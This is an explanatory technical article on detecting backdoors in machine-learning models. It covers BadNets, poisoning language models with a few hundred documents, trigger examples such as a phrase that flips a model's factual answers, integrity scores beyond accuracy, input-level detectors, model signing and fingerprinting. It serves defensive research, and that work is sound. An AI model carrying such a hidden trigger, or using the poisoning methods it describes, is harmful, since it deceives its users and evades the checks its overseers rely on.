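# Integrity measures beyond accuracy for detecting backdoors in machine-learning models

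## What a backdoor is and why accuracy does not show it

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a machine-learning model and that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. The condition is called the trigger, and it might be a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase at the start of a message. Without the trigger, the model works about as well as an honestly trained one. People usually judge a model by its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which do not contain the trigger, so accuracy does not reveal the backdoor. An integrity measure is any quantity meant to show whether someone has secretly altered a model, rather than how well the model performs.

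The problem is practical because few organisations train their models from scratch. Most buy a model, or download one and adapt it. TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA began in 2020, focused on this situation. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes buyers who must decide whether to trust a finished model while seeing little or none of its training data.

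### How a model comes to contain a hidden rule

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. An input enters as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of fixed numbers, the weights, adds some constants, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function φ:

a_i = φ(W_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

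The activations of layer i are the numbers a_i that it outputs. Unlike the weights, they change with each input.

Training sets the network's weights. The developer feeds in examples with known answers, measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Nobody writes down the resulting rules or can simply read them from the weights afterwards. Fine-tuning continues this process on a trained model, using a smaller set of examples for a new task, and takes far less computation than training from scratch.

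The developer tests the finished model on labelled examples kept out of training and counts how many it gets right. This held-out testing exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples. But it assumes that the inputs in use will resemble the held-out ones, and an attacker who controls the trigger can break that assumption at will.

Backdoors enter mainly through poisoned data or altered weights. In data poisoning, the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, and the network learns the association. The poisoned share can be tiny. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough for language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters; for the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. They did not test whether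 such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. An attacker who has the model file can instead change the weights directly before passing the file on. Reese and colleagues describe a rarer route, in which the attacker modifies the network's architecture.

A poisoned model need not contain malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoning from harmful code packed into a model file, which malware scanners can look for. A poisoned model runs the intended code, but with different weights.

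*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored model as drawing its output from one of two distributions. If the input x contains the trigger T, the model draws from a target distribution p^t(y|x). Otherwise, it draws from its baseline distribution p^b(y|x). In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a small language model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But when "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question, the same model agrees that the capital of Peru is Quito.

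### BadNets

The modern study of backdoors starts with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), though *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea of a trojan hidden in a network's weights back to work by Geigel in 2013. *BadNets* describes a user who sends a network design and training data to an outside firm and gets back trained weights. The user does not fully trust the firm, so she measures the model's accuracy on a private validation set and accepts the model only if it reaches a target a*. The attacker therefore tries to return weights that reach this target but misbehave on triggered inputs.

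Their first test case was a network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner, and in one version of the attack it made the network report each digit as the next one up. On clean images, the average error rate was 0.50% for the clean network and 0.48% for the backdoored one, so a buyer comparing accuracy would, if anything, have preferred the backdoored one. On triggered images, the backdoored network failed to give the attacker's chosen label only 0.56% of the time. Gu and colleagues concluded that validation testing alone is not sufficient to detect the attack.

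They then backdoored a detector for US road signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The stickers were meant to make the detector classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Network | Average accuracy, clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
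| Bomb image | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower image | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the averages as comparable, which is fair for the square and the flower but slightly overstated for the bomb. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, so the attack did affect ordinary performance. But a user would need an honestly trained baseline to notice the drop, and users who outsource training would not normally have one. Even with a baseline, the drop would not prove an attack, because networks that nobody has attacked often have a weak class too.

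Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US sign-recognition network to recognise Swedish signs. It scored 74.9% on clean images, compared with 72.7% for a network derived from an original without a backdoor, but its accuracy fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present. Microsoft notes that in Anthropic's earlier experiments, a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors planted in language models.

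### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored model in nearly all of the later literature. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them for a classifier f as follows, where x is a test input, y its correct label, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and y_target the label the attacker wants:

Clean accuracy: CA = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

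Attack success rate: ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target ]

Researchers also track how much an attack changes clean accuracy, ΔCA = CA_after − CA_before, which an attacker wants to keep close to zero. For models that write text, they adapt the definitions to the behaviour being studied. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. They defined clean accuracy as the share of outputs without the trigger that stayed in English, and attack success rate (ASR) as the share of outputs with the trigger that switched to German. To see how precise the backdoor was, they also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different string on which the model did not switch. On eight standard benchmarks, the backdoored model scored within one percentage point of its clean counterpart.

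An examiner can measure a model's clean accuracy at any time, but can compute its attack success rate (ASR) only with the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret. ASR is therefore a measure for researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

A line of algebra shows why the two numbers come apart. Let ε be the share of test inputs that happen to carry the trigger, and let A_T be the model's accuracy on those. Then

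measured accuracy = (1 − ε) · CA + ε · A_T

Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner, where the trigger appears, was dark in all their clean digit images. This makes ε zero, so measured accuracy equals CA however often the attack succeeds. If one test image in 10,000 did carry the trigger by accident, and the model got it wrong, measured accuracy would fall by 0.01 percentage points.

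A loss of that size is within ordinary sampling error. Suppose a buyer tests a model on 10,000 images and it labels 99% of them correctly. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n inputs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. Another sample of 10,000 similar images could easily have given 98.9% or 99.1%. If the delivered model scores 99.0% and a clean version scores 99.1%, the difference is ten images, and the buyer learns nothing about tampering from it. Testing on a million images would reduce the standard error to 0.01 points and make the gap statistically significant, but two clean training runs that start from different random weights can differ by as much. The backdoored digit reader also scored higher than the clean one, so a search for lost accuracy would have missed it.

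Searching for a trigger by trying every possibility quickly becomes impractical as the trigger gets longer. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000. With a vocabulary of that size, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million prompts a second would take 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years, and testing every four-token trigger would take roughly 200,000 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that one prompt is enough to test each candidate and that the examiner will recognise the misbehaviour.

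Undirected sampling does little better. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. The paper reports that only one of 512 outputs sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

The search can sometimes be shorter. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers can also activate a backdoor, and so can quite different words, according to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026). If the first two of the three tokens were enough, the examiner would have 2.5 billion candidates to test and would finish in about 42 minutes. However, an examiner cannot know in advance whether a shorter search will work on a given model.

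### What an examiner asks, and with what in hand

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean three different things, and a method built for one may be useless for another.

- **Is this model backdoored?** A buyer asks this before putting the model to use, and wants a verdict on the whole file.
- **Is this input triggered?** An operator asks this about each request while the model is running. A good answer can block an attack even if nobody has settled whether the model is sound.
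- **What is the trigger?** An investigator asks this in order to reproduce the hidden behaviour.

An examiner who finds a working trigger can establish that the model has a backdoor because, as Khilar points out, a candidate trigger can be verified, but knowing only that a backdoor exists does not help the examiner find its trigger. Even after a backdoor is found, it still has to be removed. Reese and colleagues warn that attempts at removal reduce accuracy on clean inputs and do not guarantee that the hidden behaviour is gone.

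The tests an examiner can run depend on their access to the model. Most customers who use a commercial model through an online interface have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. An examiner with white-box access has the model file, so they can inspect the weights and, when the model runs, the activations. Microsoft's scanner for language models needs white-box access, so it cannot examine a model that a company offers only through an interface.

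Clean data, a set of ordinary inputs that the examiner trusts, shows how the model normally behaves. Abbasi and colleagues list its scarcity among the practical constraints on defenders. The examiner may also hold a reference model, one known or assumed to be clean. Khilar's auditor has the suspect model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base. Relying on any of these resources requires an assumption. For example, comparing the suspect with a reference model is of little use if the same attacker had access to the reference.

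Most integrity measures produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as suspect. The false positive rate is the share of clean models, or clean inputs, that land above the threshold:

FPR = Pr[ score > threshold | clean ]

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more backdoors but tends to flag more clean models. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

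Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three backdoored models and flags no clean ones. A threshold of 0.3 catches all three but also flags one of the two clean models, a false positive rate of 50%. The AUC is the same at both thresholds, so a buyer who has to accept or reject models also needs the false positive rate.

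False positives were a major difficulty throughout TrojAI, and Reese and colleagues trace many of them to ordinary model errors. A network that consistently mistakes one class for another looks much like a network deliberately trained to do so. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model, produce similar behaviour. So do natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a model learns from its data without any attacker, as when it associates cows with grassy backgrounds. To reduce this confusion, the evaluation team tried to make its test models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could. False positives persisted, and the competing teams had to build filters to remove them.

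## Scores proposed to stand beside accuracy

Because clean accuracy misses backdoors and measuring attack success rate (ASR) requires the trigger, researchers have looked for scores that measure a model's integrity, to report beside accuracy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise an AI system's outputs or behaviour. A backdoor is one such modification. The term comes from information security, where specialists group integrity with confidentiality (keeping sensitive information, such as a model's weights, secret) and availability (keeping a system running when people need it).

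Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, in which an attacker makes a model less capable, from subversion, in which the attacker makes it serve the attacker's ends. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks exposes sabotage fairly easily because it measures capability. A backdoor is a form of subversion and can leave capability unchanged, so accuracy can miss it.

The integrity of ordinary software can be checked with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of a model in service with that of the authorised version. A match shows that nobody has swapped the file since its authorisation, but the authorised version may itself contain a backdoor, and exact copies of it would still have the correct hash. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case of poisoning during training, in which a security researcher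 planted malicious text in public code repositories that the developer of the language model DeepSeek R1 then used as training data.

An examiner needs a score computed from the model's behaviour or its internal numbers. Such a score can only be indirect evidence of integrity, because integrity depends on the model's history and the score measures only its present state. A natural trojan, for example, can produce a suspicious score in a model that nobody has tampered with.

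A score would have to meet four requirements to be useful to a buyer. It should not depend on how well the model does its task, or it will mostly flag weak models and repeat what accuracy already shows. The examiner must be able to compute it without the trigger. It needs a known false positive rate, measured by running it on many clean models of the same kind. Its values should also be comparable between models, since a threshold chosen on ten-class image classifiers is useless for a 200-class classifier if clean models of the two kinds score differently.

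### Footprints in three spaces

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 measures of how conspicuous a backdoor is, two of them new. They point out that no finite set of tests can establish how hard a backdoor is to detect by every possible method. Researchers can instead measure footprints, which are differences between clean and backdoored behaviour, and the team looked for these in three places.

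Ten of the measures work in the input space, the image itself, by comparing a picture with and without the trigger. Even these can rank attacks differently. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the BadNets trigger is a small patch, while the Blend attack spreads a faint second picture over the whole image. The pixel changes add up to 13.2 for the patch and 230 for the blend, so the patch looks far more discreet. But the largest change to any one pixel value is 0.81 for the patch and 0.19 for the blend, which reverses the order.

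The feature space consists of the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. One existing measure, the silhouette score, is high when triggered and clean inputs form two tight, well-separated clusters in this space. Another, the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance, measures how far apart the two sets of activations are along the directions that best separate them.

Parameter-space measures are used to detect backdoors concentrated in a few parts of the network. Each layer of an image network consists of channels, which apply their own filters to the layer's input. The upper bound on the channel Lipschitz constant (UCLC) bounds how much a channel's output can change for a given change in its input, and Tajalli and colleagues use it to estimate the channel's influence on later layers. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is how much a channel's activations change when the trigger appears.

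The main experiment applied ten attacks to four image datasets, mostly at two poisoning rates each, which produced 76 backdoored ResNet18 networks. Smaller checks used two other architectures.

### The two new measures: CDBI and TUP

The Class-Specific Davies–Bouldin Index (CDBI) compares each class of triggered images with the attacker's target class separately. This addresses a weakness of the silhouette score, which treats all triggered images as a single cluster. Some backdoored networks keep triggered images of dogs and ships in separate groups, even when each group lies close to the genuine examples of the target class.

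To compute it, Tajalli and colleagues collect the second-to-last-layer activations of clean images from the target class t and of triggered images from every other class p. They reduce these activations to points on a plane with t-SNE, a standard technique for drawing high-dimensional data as a map. Writing B_t for the clean target points and P_p for the triggered points from class p, they calculate

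DBI_(t,p) = ( S(B_t) + S(P_p) ) / M(B_t, P_p)

where S is the average distance of a group's points from the group's centre and M is the distance between the two centres. CDBI is the average of this ratio over all source classes. If both groups have a spread of 1 and their centres are 4 apart, the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. Move the centres to within 0.5 of each other and it rises to 4. A high CDBI therefore means that triggered images are mixed in with genuine ones, which is a small footprint. BadNets on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned, scored 0.57. An attack designed to reduce the separation scored 5.19 at one setting.

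CDBI's dependence on t-SNE is a weakness, because t-SNE is random and does not preserve distances. When Tajalli and colleagues redrew the map, CDBI values varied by 12–14%. The ranking of attacks also changed when they used the original activations instead of the map, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 between the two rankings on CIFAR-10. They advise using CDBI to compare attacks within one stated map, not as an absolute value.

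The second new measure, the TAC–UCLC Product (TUP), combines the two existing parameter-space measures. A channel can have great influence and nothing to do with the trigger, or respond strongly to the trigger and hardly affect the output. TUP is high for a channel that does both. For channel j, with activations a_j and a trigger-adding operation T, the change is

TAC_j = average over images x of ‖a_j(T(x)) − a_j(x)‖

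The researchers compute this for the backdoored network and for a clean network trained on the same data, then take

TUP_j = ( TAC_j, backdoored / TAC_j, clean ) · UCLC_j

Dividing by the clean network's change corrects for the size of the trigger, since a large patch disturbs a clean network's activations too. If a channel's activation changes by 12 in the backdoored network and by 3 in the clean one, and its UCLC is 2, its TUP is (12/3) × 2 = 8. A more influential channel, with a UCLC of 5, has a TUP of only 5 if its activation changes equally in both networks. The published figures average TUP over all channels of the final convolutional layer.

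Averaging TUP across channels can hide a backdoor. DFBA, one of the ten attacks, places its backdoor in a single channel per layer. Its UCLC on CIFAR-10 was 17.8, compared with 6.1 for a clean network, and its TAC was 413, while no other attack exceeded 15. Yet its average TUP was only 10.2, lower than the 16.2 for BadNets. One extreme channel among hundreds barely changes the mean, just as a few triggered images barely change accuracy. Tajalli and colleagues add that the most affected channel may also lie outside the layer they analysed.

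### How far the measures agree

If all 16 measures reflected the same property, they would rank the 76 backdoored networks in roughly the same order. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 when two measures give the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other.

| Measures compared | Average within each image collection | All collections pooled | 95% interval (pooled) |
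|---|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

Measures from the same space agree better than measures from different spaces, by 0.50 on average. Part of that gap comes from how the measures are defined, since TUP is computed from TAC and UCLC, and CDBI uses the same map as the silhouette score. Without the derived measures, the gap shrinks to 0.35, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.52 that still excludes zero. The paper's title suggests a stronger claim, that a trigger that is less noticeable in the image tends to be more noticeable inside the network. The negative correlation between input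 and parameter measures is consistent with that claim, but its interval includes zero. The division into three spaces is also imperfect, because parameter measures in the pooled data agree slightly better with feature measures than with one another.

CDBI and the silhouette score had a correlation of 0.89, so CDBI adds little to a general ranking. It is mainly useful when triggered inputs split up by class.

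No attack had the smallest footprint in all three spaces. A small footprint can mean that an attack failed rather than that it was well hidden, so footprints can be misleading without success rates. When the team retrained one attack with different random seeds, its success rate ranged from 64% to nearly 100%, and the two runs with weaker backdoors had TUP values of 5.5 and 6.6 instead of about 9.

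Tajalli and colleagues therefore propose that researchers who describe an attack as stealthy should say in which space, and report the following:

| Part of the report | What to state |
|---|---|
| Setting | What the attacker controls, and the poisoning rate |
| Effect | Clean accuracy and attack success rate |
| Input space | A pixel-level measure and, where possible, a perceptual one |
| Feature space | A measure of overall separation, plus one such as CDBI if triggered inputs may split by class |
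| Parameter space | Both trigger response and downstream influence, if the researcher has white-box access |

The template would make papers about attacks easier to compare. But it has no entry for how often clean models produce the same values, which a buyer would need to know before rejecting a model based on one of those values.

### Scores that need the trigger and scores that do not

Almost none of these measures would help a buyer. Like ASR, they are used to evaluate attacks in a laboratory. An examiner must add the trigger to an image to compute an input-space measure. CDBI and the silhouette score require the poisoned training samples, and TUP requires the trigger and a clean network trained on the same data. Tajalli and colleagues say their measures are for benchmarking attacks and for audits with full access, and do not offer them as a way to find a backdoor without the trigger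 or the poisoned samples.

UCLC is the one exception, since an examiner can compute it from the weights alone, but it would make a poor detector on the study's own figures. The clean CIFAR-10 network scored 6.09, while BadNets scored 6.59 at the higher poisoning rate and Blend scored only 5.76 at the lower rate. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, BadNets at the higher rate scored 4.64, below the clean network's 4.92. Retraining the same attack with another random seed typically changed UCLC by about 17%, or roughly one point on this scale, so differences of half a point could come from the seed alone. Only the single-channel attack stands out clearly. Other detectors use richer statistics of the weights, but this simple one cannot detect most of the attacks in the study at a usable false positive rate.

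Scores that can be computed without knowing the trigger are easier to obtain for an operator who checks each request, because an attacker must supply the trigger to use the backdoor. The operator only needs to notice that the model is responding strangely to an input.

### Five metrics for a single input

An earlier proposal, *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023), starts from the idea that a trigger overrides everything else in an image. If the part of a picture that contains the trigger is pasted into other pictures, a backdoored network should give the attacker's label for all of them. A piece of an ordinary picture should rarely have this effect.

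The detector has only black-box access to the network f and needs only the label that f outputs. It also needs a small set of trusted clean images x_1, …, x_n, with n = 30 in the experiments. Let z be the incoming image. Four of the five metrics come from cutting out the central region of one image and pasting it into the same position in another.

Robustness, r, is the share of clean images that take on z's label after receiving the centre of z:

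r = share of i for which f(x_i with the centre of z) = f(z)

If the trigger lies in the pasted region and overrides 29 of the 30 clean images, r is 0.97. If z is an ordinary image and the region leaves out most of what identifies it, r should be low.

Weakness, w, uses the same composite images but counts how many keep their own label:

w = share of i for which f(x_i with the centre of z) = f(x_i)

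A pasted trigger makes w low. This can reveal a backdoor that r misses, because a composite can receive a third label. In the BadNets digit reader that shifts each digit up by one, a triggered 3 is read as 4, but a 7 with the same trigger pasted in is read as 8. That is neither z's label, 4, nor the composite's own label, 7, so r and w are both low, but only the low w is a sign of a backdoor.

Sensitivity, s, reverses the direction of the pasting. The detector puts the centre of each clean image into z and counts how often z keeps its original label:

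s = share of i for which f(z with the centre of x_i) = f(z)

This helps when the trigger is near the edge of the picture. The pasted centre covers the ordinary content of z but leaves the trigger in place, so the network keeps giving the attacker's label and s is high. For a clean z, the new centre tends to change the label, so s tends to be low.

Inverse sensitivity, is, is the share of those same composites that take on the label of the clean image whose centre they received:

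is = share of i for which f(z with the centre of x_i) = f(x_i)

It should be high for a clean z and low for a triggered one.

Noise invariance, Inv, involves no pasting. The detector adds random noise ε_i to the whole of z and counts how often the label stays the same:

Inv = share of i for which f(z + ε_i) = f(z)

Fu and colleagues added this metric for triggers that slightly alter the entire image, so that no cut-out region can isolate them. Some levels of noise disable such a trigger but not the ordinary features, so the label changes and Inv falls.

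The trigger's size is unknown, so the detector repeats the pasting with 16 region sizes, from 10% to 90% of the image's height, and uses 16 noise levels. Each metric yields 16 numbers. Pairs of metrics share their composite images, so checking one incoming image takes 3 × 16 × 30 = 1,440 extra runs of the network.

To turn these numbers into a decision, Fu and colleagues use the local outlier factor, a standard method that scores a point by how isolated it is compared with its neighbours. They fit one such outlier detector per metric on the 30 clean images, and a sixth that combines the five scores into one, where a low score means that the input is unusual. The detector flags an input if its combined score falls below

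threshold = μ − h · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean images' combined scores. The user chooses h by trying values on another 100 clean images until the false positive rate is acceptable. That is a small sample for the purpose. A measured rate of 5% on 100 images has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 2% or 8%.

Across 15 attacks on five image collections, the detector's AUC ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. On the same attacks, the AUC of STRIP, an older method that overlays other pictures on an input and checks how much the prediction changes, ranged from 0.40 to 0.97. With the threshold rule, the detector caught 87% to 100% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 0.8% to 11.2% of clean ones. For a white-square trigger on German road signs, the attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.05%, and clean accuracy fell from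 96.6% to 94.8%. The worst results were for a trigger that subtly warps CIFAR-10 images. Its success rate fell to 12.4%, and clean accuracy dropped by nearly nine points.

Leaving out metrics shows how much each one contributes. For a sunglasses trigger on faces, the AUC was 0.99 with all five metrics and 0.57 without r. For the warped CIFAR-10 images, removing Inv reduced the AUC to 0.51, close to chance. The detector therefore depends on one metric to catch diffuse triggers, and Fu and colleagues suggest adding more like it.

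Half of the inputs in their test sets carried the trigger. The share would be far smaller in deployment, so most alarms would be false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 road-sign images carry the white square. At the measured rates, the detector would catch 98 of them and also flag about 2,950 clean images, so only about 3% of its alarms would be genuine. It may still be worth using if rejecting a clean image does little harm.

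A buyer also cannot tell from the five metrics whether a model has a backdoor, as Fu and colleagues state. When they attached the detector to a clean digit reader, accuracy fell from 98.95% to 95.86% because the detector rejected some ordinary images. An operator could not easily distinguish these false alarms from rare attacks. The method needs no trigger and does not use task performance, but it gives no score for comparing models.

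### Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

Researchers also use attack success rate (ASR) to judge attempts to remove a backdoor. They usually count an attempt as successful if ASR has fallen close to zero and clean accuracy has barely dropped. In several papers, researchers argue for different reasons that this pair of numbers is misleading.

One problem is that ASR counts only the outcome the attacker wanted. Suppose a repaired network receives 1,000 triggered stop signs and reads 20 as speed limits, 500 as stop signs and 480 as something else. Its ASR is 2%, but the trigger still causes an error half the time. *BDFirewall* (2025), which presents a defence that cleans inputs before the model processes them, therefore also reports accuracy on triggered inputs against their true labels:

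PA = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y ]

In the stop-sign example, PA is 50%. ASR can also mislead when evaluating language models. If the attacker planted one fixed sentence of refusal and the evaluator counts only that exact sentence, a model that now refuses in other words has an ASR of zero but is still unusable whenever the trigger appears. Researchers can easily address this by reporting both PA and ASR. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* that BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite, already includes a measure of robust accuracy.

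Song and colleagues themselves raise a different problem, which concerns the other half of the pair. They repaired a backdoored CIFAR-100 network until its ASR was 0.05%, and its overall clean accuracy even rose by 0.72 points. Yet in each of three repetitions, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points. The change in overall accuracy is a weighted average of the changes in each class,

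ΔA = Σ_c w_c · R_c

where w_c is the share of test images in class c and R_c the change in that class's accuracy. With 100 equal classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the total by only 0.25 points, and small gains elsewhere easily cover it. They propose reporting the largest loss in any class, and a summary of the worst-hit classes, next to the usual two numbers. The damage was not confined to the attacker's target class, so checking that class alone would not be enough.

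The more serious charge is that a backdoor can survive while its ASR is near zero. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, propose a backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) to measure what remains. They first find the neurons in the original backdoored model A that respond most to the trigger. They then feed triggered inputs to A, to the repaired model D and to a clean model C, and calculate how similar those neurons' activations are in each pair of models. With S_l for the similarity at layer l, and N layers,

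BEC = (1/N) · Σ_l [ S_l(D,A) − S_l(C,A) ] / [ S_l(A,A) − S_l(C,A) ]

The backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean model. If, in one layer, the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.85 and the clean model's is 0.25, that layer contributes (0.85 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.8. In the paper's comparison of several attacks and repair methods, BEC stayed high even where the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen almost to zero.

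A high BEC does not by itself prove that a usable backdoor remains. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so if the repair changes them only slightly, many activations will look alike for that reason alone. But Zhu and colleagues, like *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), also restored the hidden behaviour in repaired models with a low ASR, so at least those models still contained the backdoor.

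The criticism therefore applies only to a low ASR, which shows only that the trigger in the test no longer produces the planted result. A high ASR is still conclusive, because the hidden behaviour has actually occurred. BEC measures a repair more fully, but it requires even more of the examiner, who must have the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean model for comparison.

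## Comparing a model with a trusted reference

An examiner who has a trustworthy version of a model can check whether the model being examined still matches that version. This is simpler than determining whether the model contains a backdoor. If no trustworthy version exists, the examiner can sometimes build one, or check a record of how the developer trained the model.

### Hashes and signatures

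Comparing hashes shows whether a model file on disk matches the trusted copy, provided that the reference hash is genuine. An attacker who can replace a model on a download site may also be able to replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures address this problem because the publisher creates the signature with a private key, and forging one without that key is infeasible. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

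*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard signature format for models. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. The format lists the hash of every file, and the publisher signs the list. If someone changes a single weight, the file containing it no longer matches its listed hash. If they also change the list, the signature check fails.

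A signature protects a model only after it is signed. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends signing during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model, deploys it or builds another model from it. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that signing a model file doesn't verify where the training data came from or what the model outputs in service. Checking the stored file also misses changes made after the model is loaded. Abbasi and colleagues, for example, describe attacks that alter weights in a running machine's memory.

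### Fingerprints for a remote model

A customer who uploads a model to a cloud provider has only black-box access to the copy the provider runs, so the customer cannot hash it. He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), proposed a way to check the remote copy. The customer uses the original model to prepare a few special inputs, records its outputs on them, and later sends the same inputs to the provider. If any output differs, the provider is running a different model.

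Ordinary inputs are poor for this purpose because a careful attacker leaves the outputs on them unchanged. The best test input v would be the one whose output moves furthest when the weights W change by some amount Δw:

v = the x that maximises ‖f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x)‖²

The customer does not know Δw. But for a small change, each output f_i moves by approximately its gradient with respect to the weights, multiplied by Δw. He and colleagues therefore look for inputs with large gradients, and define the sensitivity of an input as

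S(x) = Σ_i ‖∂f_i(W, x)/∂W‖²

For example, if a model has a single weight and computes f = w · x, its gradient with respect to w is x, so its sensitivity is x². If someone raises w by 0.01, the output rises by 0.01 for x = 1 and by 0.1 for x = 10, so the change is easier to notice at x = 10.

The search starts with a natural image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase S. It must keep the pixel values valid and the image close to the original, so that the provider cannot easily recognise the test and answer it with an intact copy of the model.

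One such image may not be enough, because if a neuron outputs zero for that image, small changes to the weights attached to it don't affect the result. He and colleagues therefore generate many sensitive images and choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. At each step, they add the image that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

On a face-recognition network with a backdoor, a test with one optimised image missed the tampering 5.93% of the time, compared with 0.22% for two images and less than 0.01% for three. It took 38 ordinary images to reach that last rate. The hardest case was a compressed copy of a model, where eight optimised images gave a miss rate of 0.04%, the basis of the paper's headline detection rate of over 99.95%. These figures are averages over many repetitions of the test on four attacks from 2019 or earlier, so they are weaker evidence about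 other attacks. He and colleagues also optimised the images only for the last layer's weights, arguing that every existing attack had to change that layer.

They report that the test is guaranteed to produce no false positives, because the same network always gives the same output for the same input. That holds if the provider's hardware performs the same arithmetic. Different graphics processors (GPUs) can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so a customer who compares many decimal places could get a false alarm. A true alarm doesn't necessarily mean there is a backdoor, because the test detects any change in the weights, including compression meant only to save storage.

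### Reference models for semantic backdoors

Fingerprinting needs the correct model, but a customer who pays someone else to train a model never has it. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) shows how an examiner can train reference models instead.

They look for semantic backdoors, which are triggered by a whole category of natural inputs rather than a patch or pattern. In one example, the attacker adds pictures of fruit and vegetables to the training data of a ten-class image classifier and labels them all "horse". The model still recognises horses, but it also classifies fruit as horses. Detectors that search for a small patch can't find one here because the trigger doesn't use one.

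The method assumes that the examiner knows the clean training data and the full training recipe. Few buyers do, but a consumer protection authority can learn both through mystery shopping, in which it poses as an ordinary customer, gives a training service a dataset and instructions of its choosing, and examines the model it gets back. Repeating the training and comparing weights is not enough, because parallel computation and rounding make the weights differ even between two runs without tampering. The authority also needs to know how much untampered models differ from one another.

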